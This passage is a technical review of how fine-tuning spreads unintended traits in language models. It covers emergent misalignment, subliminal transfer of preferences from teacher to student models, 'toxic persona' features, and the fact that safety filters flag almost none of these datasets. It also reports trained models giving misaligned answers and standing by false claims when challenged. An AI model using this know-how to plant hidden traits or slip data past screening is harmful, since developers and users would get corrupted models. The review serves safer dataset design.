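
| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
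|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Business advice, left-leaning | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

Fifty answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict had nearly the same effect as 200 openly left-leaning answers on economics. The shifts extended to everyday matters such as holiday plans, but not to control questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. They spread much further from the training subject than in the survey experiments by Liu and colleagues, where training on partisan answers moved a model on neighbouring questions.

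The balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, because the model had started further to the left than the answers were. A dataset's slant therefore has to be judged against the model's existing stance as well as against a neutral point.

The oddest result came from training on music preferences. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 conversational answers about songs and artists that favoured country music, a taste they associated with American conservatives. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, the model trained on these answers scored 0.65 for extreme content on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the free-market economics model and 0.09 for the original GPT-4.1. Many of these prompts were leading, so the scores reflect what the models can produce under pressure and would be much lower in ordinary conversations.

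Three other judge models, two of them from other companies, gave almost the same ratings, and the pattern also appeared when the model had to choose between two options. Other checks found smaller effects, so the direction of the spread is better established than its size. On an established set of American opinion questions, the model's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In the open-weight Gemma-3 12B, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

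Tone alone can affect how a model behaves. The same researchers wrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine that often mentioned purity. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 was less willing to correct users with dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, compared with 0.10 for a model trained on false claims about food. A judge also rated its answers as more credulous on health, religion and fashion, but scores on the control questions moved by 0.27 too, so the judge may have mistaken style for opinion in part of that shift. The drop in pushback is harder to explain that way. In the political experiments, rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual tone weakened the spread of political views beyond economics.

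### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on answers written by another, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that the model being trained can pick up preferences of the other model from text unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning.

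*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can spread from model to model in a similar way.

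A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and that a small change $\delta_T$ in the teacher's weights gives it the trait. This changes its outputs on the number prompts by about $J\delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs changes the student's weights by

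$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta_T, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The product on the right is positive whenever the trait has any effect on the numbers, which means that the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction. The same weights also produce answers about animals, so the preference can come along. If the student started from different weights, its own $J$ would differ and the argument would fail. The calculation suits a fine-tuned teacher best. A teacher that merely has an instruction in its prompt has the same weights as the student, so there it is only an analogy.

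Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the low-rank adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instruction used during training.

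In contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model, Pythia-160M. They also found far weaker transfer between models that had started from different weights. With identical models, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points.

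The signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number opened the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Training on these lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, a larger family. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that preferences related to the teacher's trait often rise in the student too. When adapting a model's values, it is safest not to have a biased copy of the same model write the training answers. Graham and colleagues used Claude to write the data for GPT-4.1 partly for this reason.

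### A character already present in the model

Subliminal learning needs its own explanation, because a list of numbers reveals nothing about its author to a reader. The other effects may share a cause, although *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the cause of emergent misalignment as contested in November 2026. The leading explanation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text by all sorts of people and therefore has to represent many kinds of speaker. Its probability of giving an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then roughly an average over characters $c$:

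$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose there are only two characters. The careful one has a prior probability of 99% and writes flawed code 1% of the time, while the reckless one has a prior probability of 1% and writes it 80% of the time. After one unrequested flaw, a reader should raise the probability of the reckless character from 1% to 45%, and after a second, to 98%. But if the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, both characters might supply it 80% of the time. The answer is then no evidence of who wrote it, so the probability stays at 1%. This reproduces the difference between the insecure code and the security-course control.

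Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it can similarly fit the 6,000 answers in two ways. The narrow change raises the careful character's rate of flawed code. The broad change gives the reckless character more weight, which makes all 6,000 answers more probable at once and also changes the model's answers about money and dictators. Graham and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the broad change is easier for a model to learn.

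Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that later layers use. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

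The feature with the strongest effect responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them. The change in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Activation rose noticeably when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar features for deception and sarcasm across four open-weight models. Adding a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

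Reinforcement learning offers indirect evidence that fine-tuning draws on a bad character the model can already produce. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so this result would be surprising if training had to build the character from nothing. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained this way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

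The persona explanation covers the harmless datasets too. Someone who uses bird names from 1838 probably lived in the 19th century, and someone whose life matches Hitler's in 90 respects is Hitler. The explanation also fits one result from the political experiments, where a model trained on answers by a snobbish lover of classical music moved to the right on some subjects and to the left on others, such as the environment. That mix looks more like the views of a particular kind of professor than a party programme.

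Playing a character and becoming misaligned leave different traces in a model's activations. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. The models identified as the right person 98.4% of the time. The researchers then scored statements with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They set the average score for false statements to 0 and for true statements to 1. On this scale, outdated claims that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05. After training that caused emergent misalignment, false statements about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28.

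The misaligned model also stood by its false statements more often when challenged, in 56% of cases compared with 14.2%. The two sets of statements differed in content, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that emergent misalignment involves more than playing a role. If "persona" means a role the model plays without changing its internal record of the facts, the word describes the historical characters better than it describes emergent misalignment.

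### Shared directions inside the model

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training changes internal directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to influence unrelated answers. The broad effects would then be a by-product of how the network stores information. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, set out to test this against the view that training changes the model's representation of who is speaking.

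Nadaf used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not had any bad training. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker. Repeating this for many answers gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four fields, including computer code. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

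Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Removing the subspace from an activation $h$ gives

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Nadaf applied this at selected layers throughout a narrow fine-tune that would normally cause broad misalignment. In a second experiment, he added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned this way. In a third, he left the activations alone and removed the subspace from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights.

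| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad training with no intervention | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from activations during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed instead | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% |
| Subspace removed from the gradient during training | 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without removal |

The first four rows are strong evidence that directions encoding a reckless speaker exist before the bad training and help cause its broad effects. This is compatible with the idea of shared directions, because a persona has to be stored somehow, and these experiments suggest that it is stored as a set of directions that several fields have in common. The experiments also make it less likely that the overlap between fields is an accident of training.

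The last row needs more caution. Training may produce the same activations through other weights, so blocking one set has no effect, or Nadaf may have blocked the wrong weights. When he instead blocked directions taken from the weight changes of models that had become misaligned, misalignment fell slightly on his more sensitive measure.

Two other results limit what we can conclude from the study. Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from representing any bad character at all, which would make it useless as a precise remedy. The security-course control also failed in this model. Training on insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the security-course version led to 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result.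 A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step. The study also covers just one model.

### Training against what the model holds true

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose that the damage comes from training a model to assert what it represents as false. They had the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then make them progressively worse. A mildly wrong trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the worst might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each level.

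In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four fields, misalignment was higher when the original model more strongly disbelieved the training answers, with correlations above 0.8. After training, the models readily gave wrong answers, but when given a true and a false option, they still assigned the true one a higher probability.

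This experiment cannot separate the effects of disbelief and wrongness, because the two rise together. Absurd answers also suggest a peculiar speaker, such as a liar or a joker, so the persona explanation would predict much the same result. A second experiment separated them better by keeping the false claim constant. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly preferred, and made two datasets for each. One contained answers from a model told to assert a false outcome and never admit it. The other contained answers from a model given a coherent description of a world in which that outcome was true. Neither set of instructions appeared in the training data.

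They then measured how far the truth had survived the training, using a probe like the one described above:

$$b = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the probe's average scores for true and false statements about the event, and $\sigma$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. A large $b$ means the model still represents the true version as true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story caused less misalignment than the bare assertion. Among the models trained on bare assertions, $b$ and misalignment correlated at 0.96, excluding one outlier about Pluto.

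That is impressive for a single measure, but it rests on a dozen facts and mainly one model, and the two datasets still differed in wording. Disbelief also cannot explain all the results. The security-course data contained the same flawed code as the original set, so any difference in effect must come from what the request implied. The economics answers were defensible and the bird names were real, so a model has no particular reason to disbelieve them, yet training on them changed its answers on other subjects.

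The persona explanation remains the simplest fit to the whole range of results, and disbelief may help determine which persona emerges. Someone who knowingly says something false is a liar, and a liar can be expected to misbehave in other ways. But this combination does not yet explain one result from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who tested both datasets against eight persona vectors, directions that represent traits such as dishonesty and evil. The vectors distinguished false data from true data, but not the more damaging version from the less damaging one. Either the relevant trait was not among the eight, or something besides the persona contributed to the difference.

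### Questions to ask of a dataset

Standard screening would have caught very little of this. In the same study, a safety filter called Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset of false facts, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% or more of openly harmful medical and financial advice. These filters check each example for harmful content, but the effects described here often depend on what the examples have in common. A more useful check is to read a sample of the data in one sitting and ask what sort of person would write all of it and what else that person would believe.

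The side effects of training data may depend on its tone as much as its content, as the wellness articles showed. They also depend on the prompts. A prompt can supply a reason for an answer that would be strange or biased coming from an assistant, as the security-course requests did. Persona prompts do this for survey data. When the prompt describes an elderly American, a devout answer reflects that American more than the assistant. Giving a reason in the prompt doesn't fully prevent side effects, since GPT-4.1 still misbehaved when later prompts resembled the training prompts. Persona prompts for different countries closely resemble each other, which may be one reason training Bielik on American personas changed its answers for Chinese ones.

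A guess about the speaker can also be tested before training, with little compute. Graham and colleagues put five random examples from a dataset into the original model's prompt, told it to answer in the same manner, and asked about other subjects. They repeated this with five different draws. The answers usually shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less, and on some subjects only the fine-tuned model's answers shifted. With insecure code, the prompted model showed no broad misalignment. The test can therefore reveal a problem, but a clean result does not rule one out. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, once training has begun, how strongly a persona appears on the trained subject in many cases predicts how strongly it appears elsewhere.

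Survey data can partly show what else a speaker is likely to believe. Among real respondents, views on religion correlate with views on working mothers, so a model trained only on a group's answers about religion may also change its answers about family roles. If the group is devout but has liberal views on working mothers, its religious answers alone suggest a speaker who doesn't share those liberal views. The dataset should then include the group's answers on family roles, and on any other subject where its views differ from what its best-known views would suggest.

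## Choosing the training settings, with low-rank adapters and small datasets

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can produce different side effects depending on the training settings. These include which weights to train, how far to move them at each step (the learning rate), how many examples to use per step (the batch size) and how many times to go through the dataset (the number of epochs). Even a small low-rank adapter can change a lot outside the training subject, because an adapter's size does not determine how many prompts it affects.

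### What a low-rank adapter changes

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix $W$ takes a list of activations $x$ and turns it into a new list, $Wx$. Full fine-tuning can change every number in $W$. The method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is usually between 4 and 256. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update, and dividing $\alpha$ by $r$ keeps the update's size from depending mainly on the rank. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero at first and the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

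A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so there are 131,072 trainable parameters, 0.78% as many as in the full matrix. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and one third the memory use.

For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ to the output. The product $Ax$ contains $r$ numbers, each measuring how far $x$ points along one row of $A$, and $B$ converts those numbers into a change in the output. The adapter can therefore change the output for any input with a component along the rows of $A$, whatever the input's subject.

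In a two-dimensional example, let $W$ leave its input unchanged, and let $r = \alpha = 1$. The training data contain only the input $(1, 0)$, which might stand for a question put to an American persona. Training produces $A = (1, 0)$ and a column $B$ with entries 0 and 0.5. The input $(0.8, 0.6)$, which might stand for the same question put to a Chinese persona, is not in the data.

| Input | $Ax$ | Output before training | Output after training |
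|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Not trained, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.0) |

The untrained input gets 80% of the change meant for the trained one. Another adapter, with $A = (1, -1.33)$, would have the same effect on the trained input and none on the other, because $0.8 - 1.33 \times 0.6$ is zero. Both adapters have the same training loss, so the training data don't favor the more selective one.

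Gradient descent won't find the selective adapter by itself either. For a single input $x$, every row of the gradient for $A$ is a multiple of $x^\top$, so training on $(1, 0)$ can change only the first entry of $A$. The second entry changes only when the data include an input such as $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the data also specify that the output for that input should stay the same, the loss favors an adapter that distinguishes the two inputs.

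Full fine-tuning has the same problem, since each row of its gradient for one input is also a multiple of $x^\top$. An adapter is more limited because it can respond to at most $r$ independent input directions in each matrix. A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the example is only a rough picture. Still, it suggests how similar persona prompts could cause side effects, since their activations probably overlap.

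### Memorising examples or learning too general a shift

Although an adapter is small compared with the model, it can still memorise a narrow dataset. For example, rank-16 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers have about 40 million trainable parameters, which is easily enough to memorise a thousand survey answers.

Overfitting shows up when training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples, which the model has not trained on, stops falling or rises. Suppose half of a group answers 1 to a question and half answers 10. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, the best possible for new members of the group. If each prompt also contains a respondent number, the model can learn over several epochs which number goes with which answer, and its training loss approaches zero. Given a new number, it may then put 95% probability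 on one of the two answers more or less at random. Its loss is 0.05 when that answer is right and 3.00 when it is wrong, an average of 1.52. The held-out loss has more than doubled, although the model still picks the right answer half the time.

This check works only if the held-out examples are new. If the same respondent's answers appear in both sets, or the same question appears in two wordings, memorised answers will look like learning. The held-out examples also share any quirks of the dataset they came from. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched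 the lengths, the second round did cause misalignment, so the apparent resistance had depended on a superficial feature of the data.

Neither training loss nor held-out loss measures how the model treats people outside the dataset. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) looked for a warning sign that would not require testing the model's other abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved. None of these noticeably distinguished the runs that badly damaged other abilities from those that did not.

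It takes three sets of answers to tell memorising from a shift that is too general:

| | Training examples | New examples from the target group | Non-target groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Better | No better, or worse | No consistent pattern |
| Too general a shift | Better | Better | Moved in the same direction |
| Intended result | Better | Better | Unchanged |

Bielik fits the middle row, since it improved for Americans on a question outside its training data and its Chinese personas changed too. Fewer epochs, a smaller adapter or more varied examples from the target group can reduce memorising. To teach a model which groups a pattern doesn't apply to, the data must include examples from groups whose answers should stay the same, so more American examples would not have taught Bielik this.

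### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

The belief that adapters are gentler than full fine-tuning comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and science. After training on about 110,000 programming examples, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on those tests and a model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 0.509. The adapter model also learned less, solving 42% of a set of programming problems after four epochs, whereas full fine-tuning reached 50% at its best. A rank-256 adapter matched that 50% and still caused less forgetting. In mathematics, a rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning caused almost the same amount of forgetting.

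*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares how the two methods change a model's weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction $v$, stretches it by a factor $\sigma$ (the singular value) and sends it to an output direction $u$. The pieces with the largest $\sigma$ dominate what the matrix does. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing dominant pieces, while adapters often added new dominant pieces, called intruder dimensions, with directions nearly perpendicular to all the original ones.

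They then shrank the largest new piece in each matrix to see whether it caused the forgetting:

$$W_\lambda = W' + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^{\top}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the piece unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original pieces of similar size made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that some of the forgetting is unnecessary for learning the task. Low rank doesn't guarantee a mild effect, however, because at high learning rates the adapters accumulated many new directions and caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning did.

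More recent results disagree about which method is better overall. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six adapter methods, with a learning rate chosen separately for each, and found that plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. That comparison did not include full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning and reached the opposite conclusion from Biderman and colleagues. For every adapter trained on GPT-2, it found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama-2-7B.

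The two conclusions are compatible. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rates where each learned the most. Liu, Wang and Zhang could reproduce their result that way, but full fine-tuning did better once they also considered lower learning rates. This advantage holds only when fine-tuning uses the same optimiser (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. In a synthetic experiment, they also found signs that models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, tend to memorise rather than learn patterns, which would be a drawback with small datasets.

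Studies disagree on whether adapters reduce forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in a row, as a developer might do when adding one country after another. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a small older language model, showed 19.9% forgetting under full fine-tuning and 0.6% with adapters, although final accuracy was lower with adapters (59.5% compared with 64.5%). Shuttleworth and colleagues found that a similar model deteriorated faster with adapters than with full fine-tuning over six tasks. They merged each adapter into the weights before training the next one, so the new directions accumulated. Keeping a separate adapter for each country would avoid this, provided that the software can select the right one.

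### When one direction is enough

A tiny adapter can change a model a lot. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with an adapter of rank 1, and Rao and colleagues reproduced the result. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the matrix's output, whatever the input. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers.

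The scaling factor partly explains why so little is enough. Rao and colleagues used $\alpha = 256$, so the formula multiplies $BA$ by 256, compared with 2 for their rank-32 adapter. Low rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change a layer's output, but not the size of the change. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained at rank 1. They used it to steer the original model and removed it from two other fine-tuned versions, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). This fits the evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a character the model already represents.

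An adapter's limited capacity may even make a broad change more likely. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, once with a rank-32 adapter and once by updating all its weights. With the adapter, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They argue that an adapter has little room to learn the narrow habit separately, so it learns the reckless persona as a shortcut, which full fine-tuning makes unnecessary.

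Nief and colleagues similarly found that subliminal learning disappeared under full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used it with openly harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, roughly a fifth of answers were misaligned. They tested only Qwen models, and their two insecure-code runs also differed in learning rate and training software.

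### Safety and fairness across adapter methods

Early work found no general loss of fairness from using adapters. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks such as detecting hate speech against different religious groups. LoRA treated groups less equally in some cases, but these often disappeared with a stronger base model or a different definition of fairness. The adapter's rank made little difference to fairness. Most of the tests measured whether a model did its new job equally well for each group, so they are weaker evidence about biases on subjects outside the training data.

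Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, tested for that kind of side effect. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 20,800 examples from ordinary chat datasets, using LoRA at rank 4 and three other methods that train few parameters. IA³ learns factors that scale some of the model's activations. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and train artificial tokens placed before the user's prompt. They then tested 235 fine-tuned models with 330 harmful requests and nearly 16,000 BBQ questions about nine kinds of social bias.

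Average safety fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Safety tended to rise slightly with LoRA and IA³ and to fall with the two prompt-based methods, one of which, P-Tuning, made models less safe in all 11 categories of harm. The results also varied by starting model. Llama's safety was stable under every method, Gemma became significantly less safe, and Mistral showed both large gains and large losses in safety.

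Fairness deteriorated more clearly. When a BBQ question gives no basis for choosing between two people, the correct answer is that one can't tell. A quarter of the fine-tuned models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy on such questions. IA³ did the least damage, followed by LoRA, but no method consistently reduced bias. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. The categories that had been fairest before training tended to lose the most, although nothing in the training data was meant to change the models' views of these groups.

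These figures may understate the worst cases, because the researchers excluded 10 models that failed to run properly and 19 whose conversational ability had collapsed. The results support choosing LoRA or IA³ over the prompt-based methods for models of this size. The researchers did not test full fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether adapters are safer than training all the weights.

### Learning rate, epochs, rank and layers

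The learning rate has the best-supported effect on forgetting. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on tests of other abilities. When the new task was science questions, the settings that scored highest on it gained 2.2 points and lost an extra 7.1 elsewhere. A low learning rate did not always remove the trade-off. On American bar exam questions, the model could improve by 23.3 points with a loss of 9.9 elsewhere, but by only 7.3 if the loss had to stay under 3.

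Other studies also link lower learning rates to fewer side effects. In very small models trained first on English and then on Spanish, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports less forgetting at lower rates, with diminishing returns. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) links higher rates to faster movement of the weights and faster loss of internal information. Taraghi and colleagues found less damage to fairness at a rate of 0.00002 than at 0.001, although the choice of method and base model mattered more. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes adapters as more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the rate needs extra care with them. For learning the new task, Biderman and colleagues advise using the highest rate at which training remains stable, but someone worried about side effects should start lower.

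Most of the damage in Joshi and colleagues' experiments appeared when the model had to write something, such as code or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests were comparatively stable. If the same is true of values, a multiple-choice survey will miss some of the side effects.

The evidence on epochs is mixed. Biderman and colleagues trained for up to 16 epochs and found that forgetting grew with longer training. Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent difference in safety or fairness between one epoch and five. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, severe forgetting began early, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. In the same runs, a third epoch at a low learning rate did not fully make up for the smaller steps. All these datasets were much larger than a typical cultural one, which has only a few hundred answers, so the model sees the same answers again sooner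 and is at greater risk of memorising them.

Advice on rank is harder to give. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks learn more and forget more, while Liu, Wang and Zhang found that higher ranks offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The scaling constant $\alpha$ can confuse such comparisons. If it stays at 8, the factor $\alpha/r$ falls from 0.5 at rank 16 to only 0.03 at rank 256. Shuttleworth and colleagues got similar task scores with $\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 2r$, but more forgetting with $\alpha = 8$. Setting $\alpha = 2r$ is therefore a reasonable default, though the evidence comes from a few older models.

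Biderman and colleagues compared adapting the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, with adapting the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. The model learned less programming when they adapted only the attention matrices, and most of the gain came from adapting the feed-forward ones. They did not report whether either choice causes fewer side effects, so a recommendation to adapt every matrix is based only on how well the model learns.

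Few claims that newer versions of LoRA give better results rest on a fair test. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers proposing such methods. Only nine clearly reported repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline, and only seven clearly chose a learning rate for each from at least three candidates using separate validation data. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate for nine variants and for plain LoRA, and found that the best scores were all within 1 to 2% of each other. Some methods target forgetting directly, such as the penalty on drift in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), but for most projects it makes sense to try several learning rates with plain LoRA first.

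Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search for training settings. They start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If the average score on other abilities falls by more than 2 points, they try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. The search took four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best combined result for two of their three tasks and came within 2.72 points of it on the third.

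The same search could work for a cultural fine-tune, measuring the distance to non-target groups instead of the other abilities, although none of these studies tried it. The limit should apply to each group separately, because an average over dozens of personas can look acceptable even when the answers for one persona become far worse.

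## Removing one bias, and what happens to the others

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data made the models of Taraghi and colleagues less fair. Training a model to reduce one bias can also make its other biases worse or better. However, some apparent spillover between biases comes from general damage to the model or from practice at a particular kind of test.

### What StereoSet and BBQ measure

Most of the evidence comes from two tests. One, *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), covers stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. In one part of the test, each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. For example, "My neighbor is Hispanic" is followed by a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), an anti-stereotype ("He went to college and is a teacher") and an unrelated sentence ("Dogs have funny tails"). Researchers calculate the probability the model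 assigns to each continuation, rather than asking it to pick one.

The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items for which the stereotypical continuation is more probable than the anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50 means no overall preference. The language score (LMS) is the percentage of items for which at least one of the two meaningful continuations is more probable than the unrelated one, so the ideal is 100. The combined score (ICAT) is

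$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of $90 \times 40/50 = 72$. Suppose that debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 and the language score to 78. The combined score is now $78 \times 45/50 = 70.2$. It has fallen because the model is worse at recognising sensible text, even though it is less biased, so a lower combined score is not evidence of more bias.

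The stereotype score can also make a poor model look unbiased, because a model that assigned probabilities at random would score a perfect 50. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five early methods on models such as BERT and GPT-2. Better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether a method had reduced bias.

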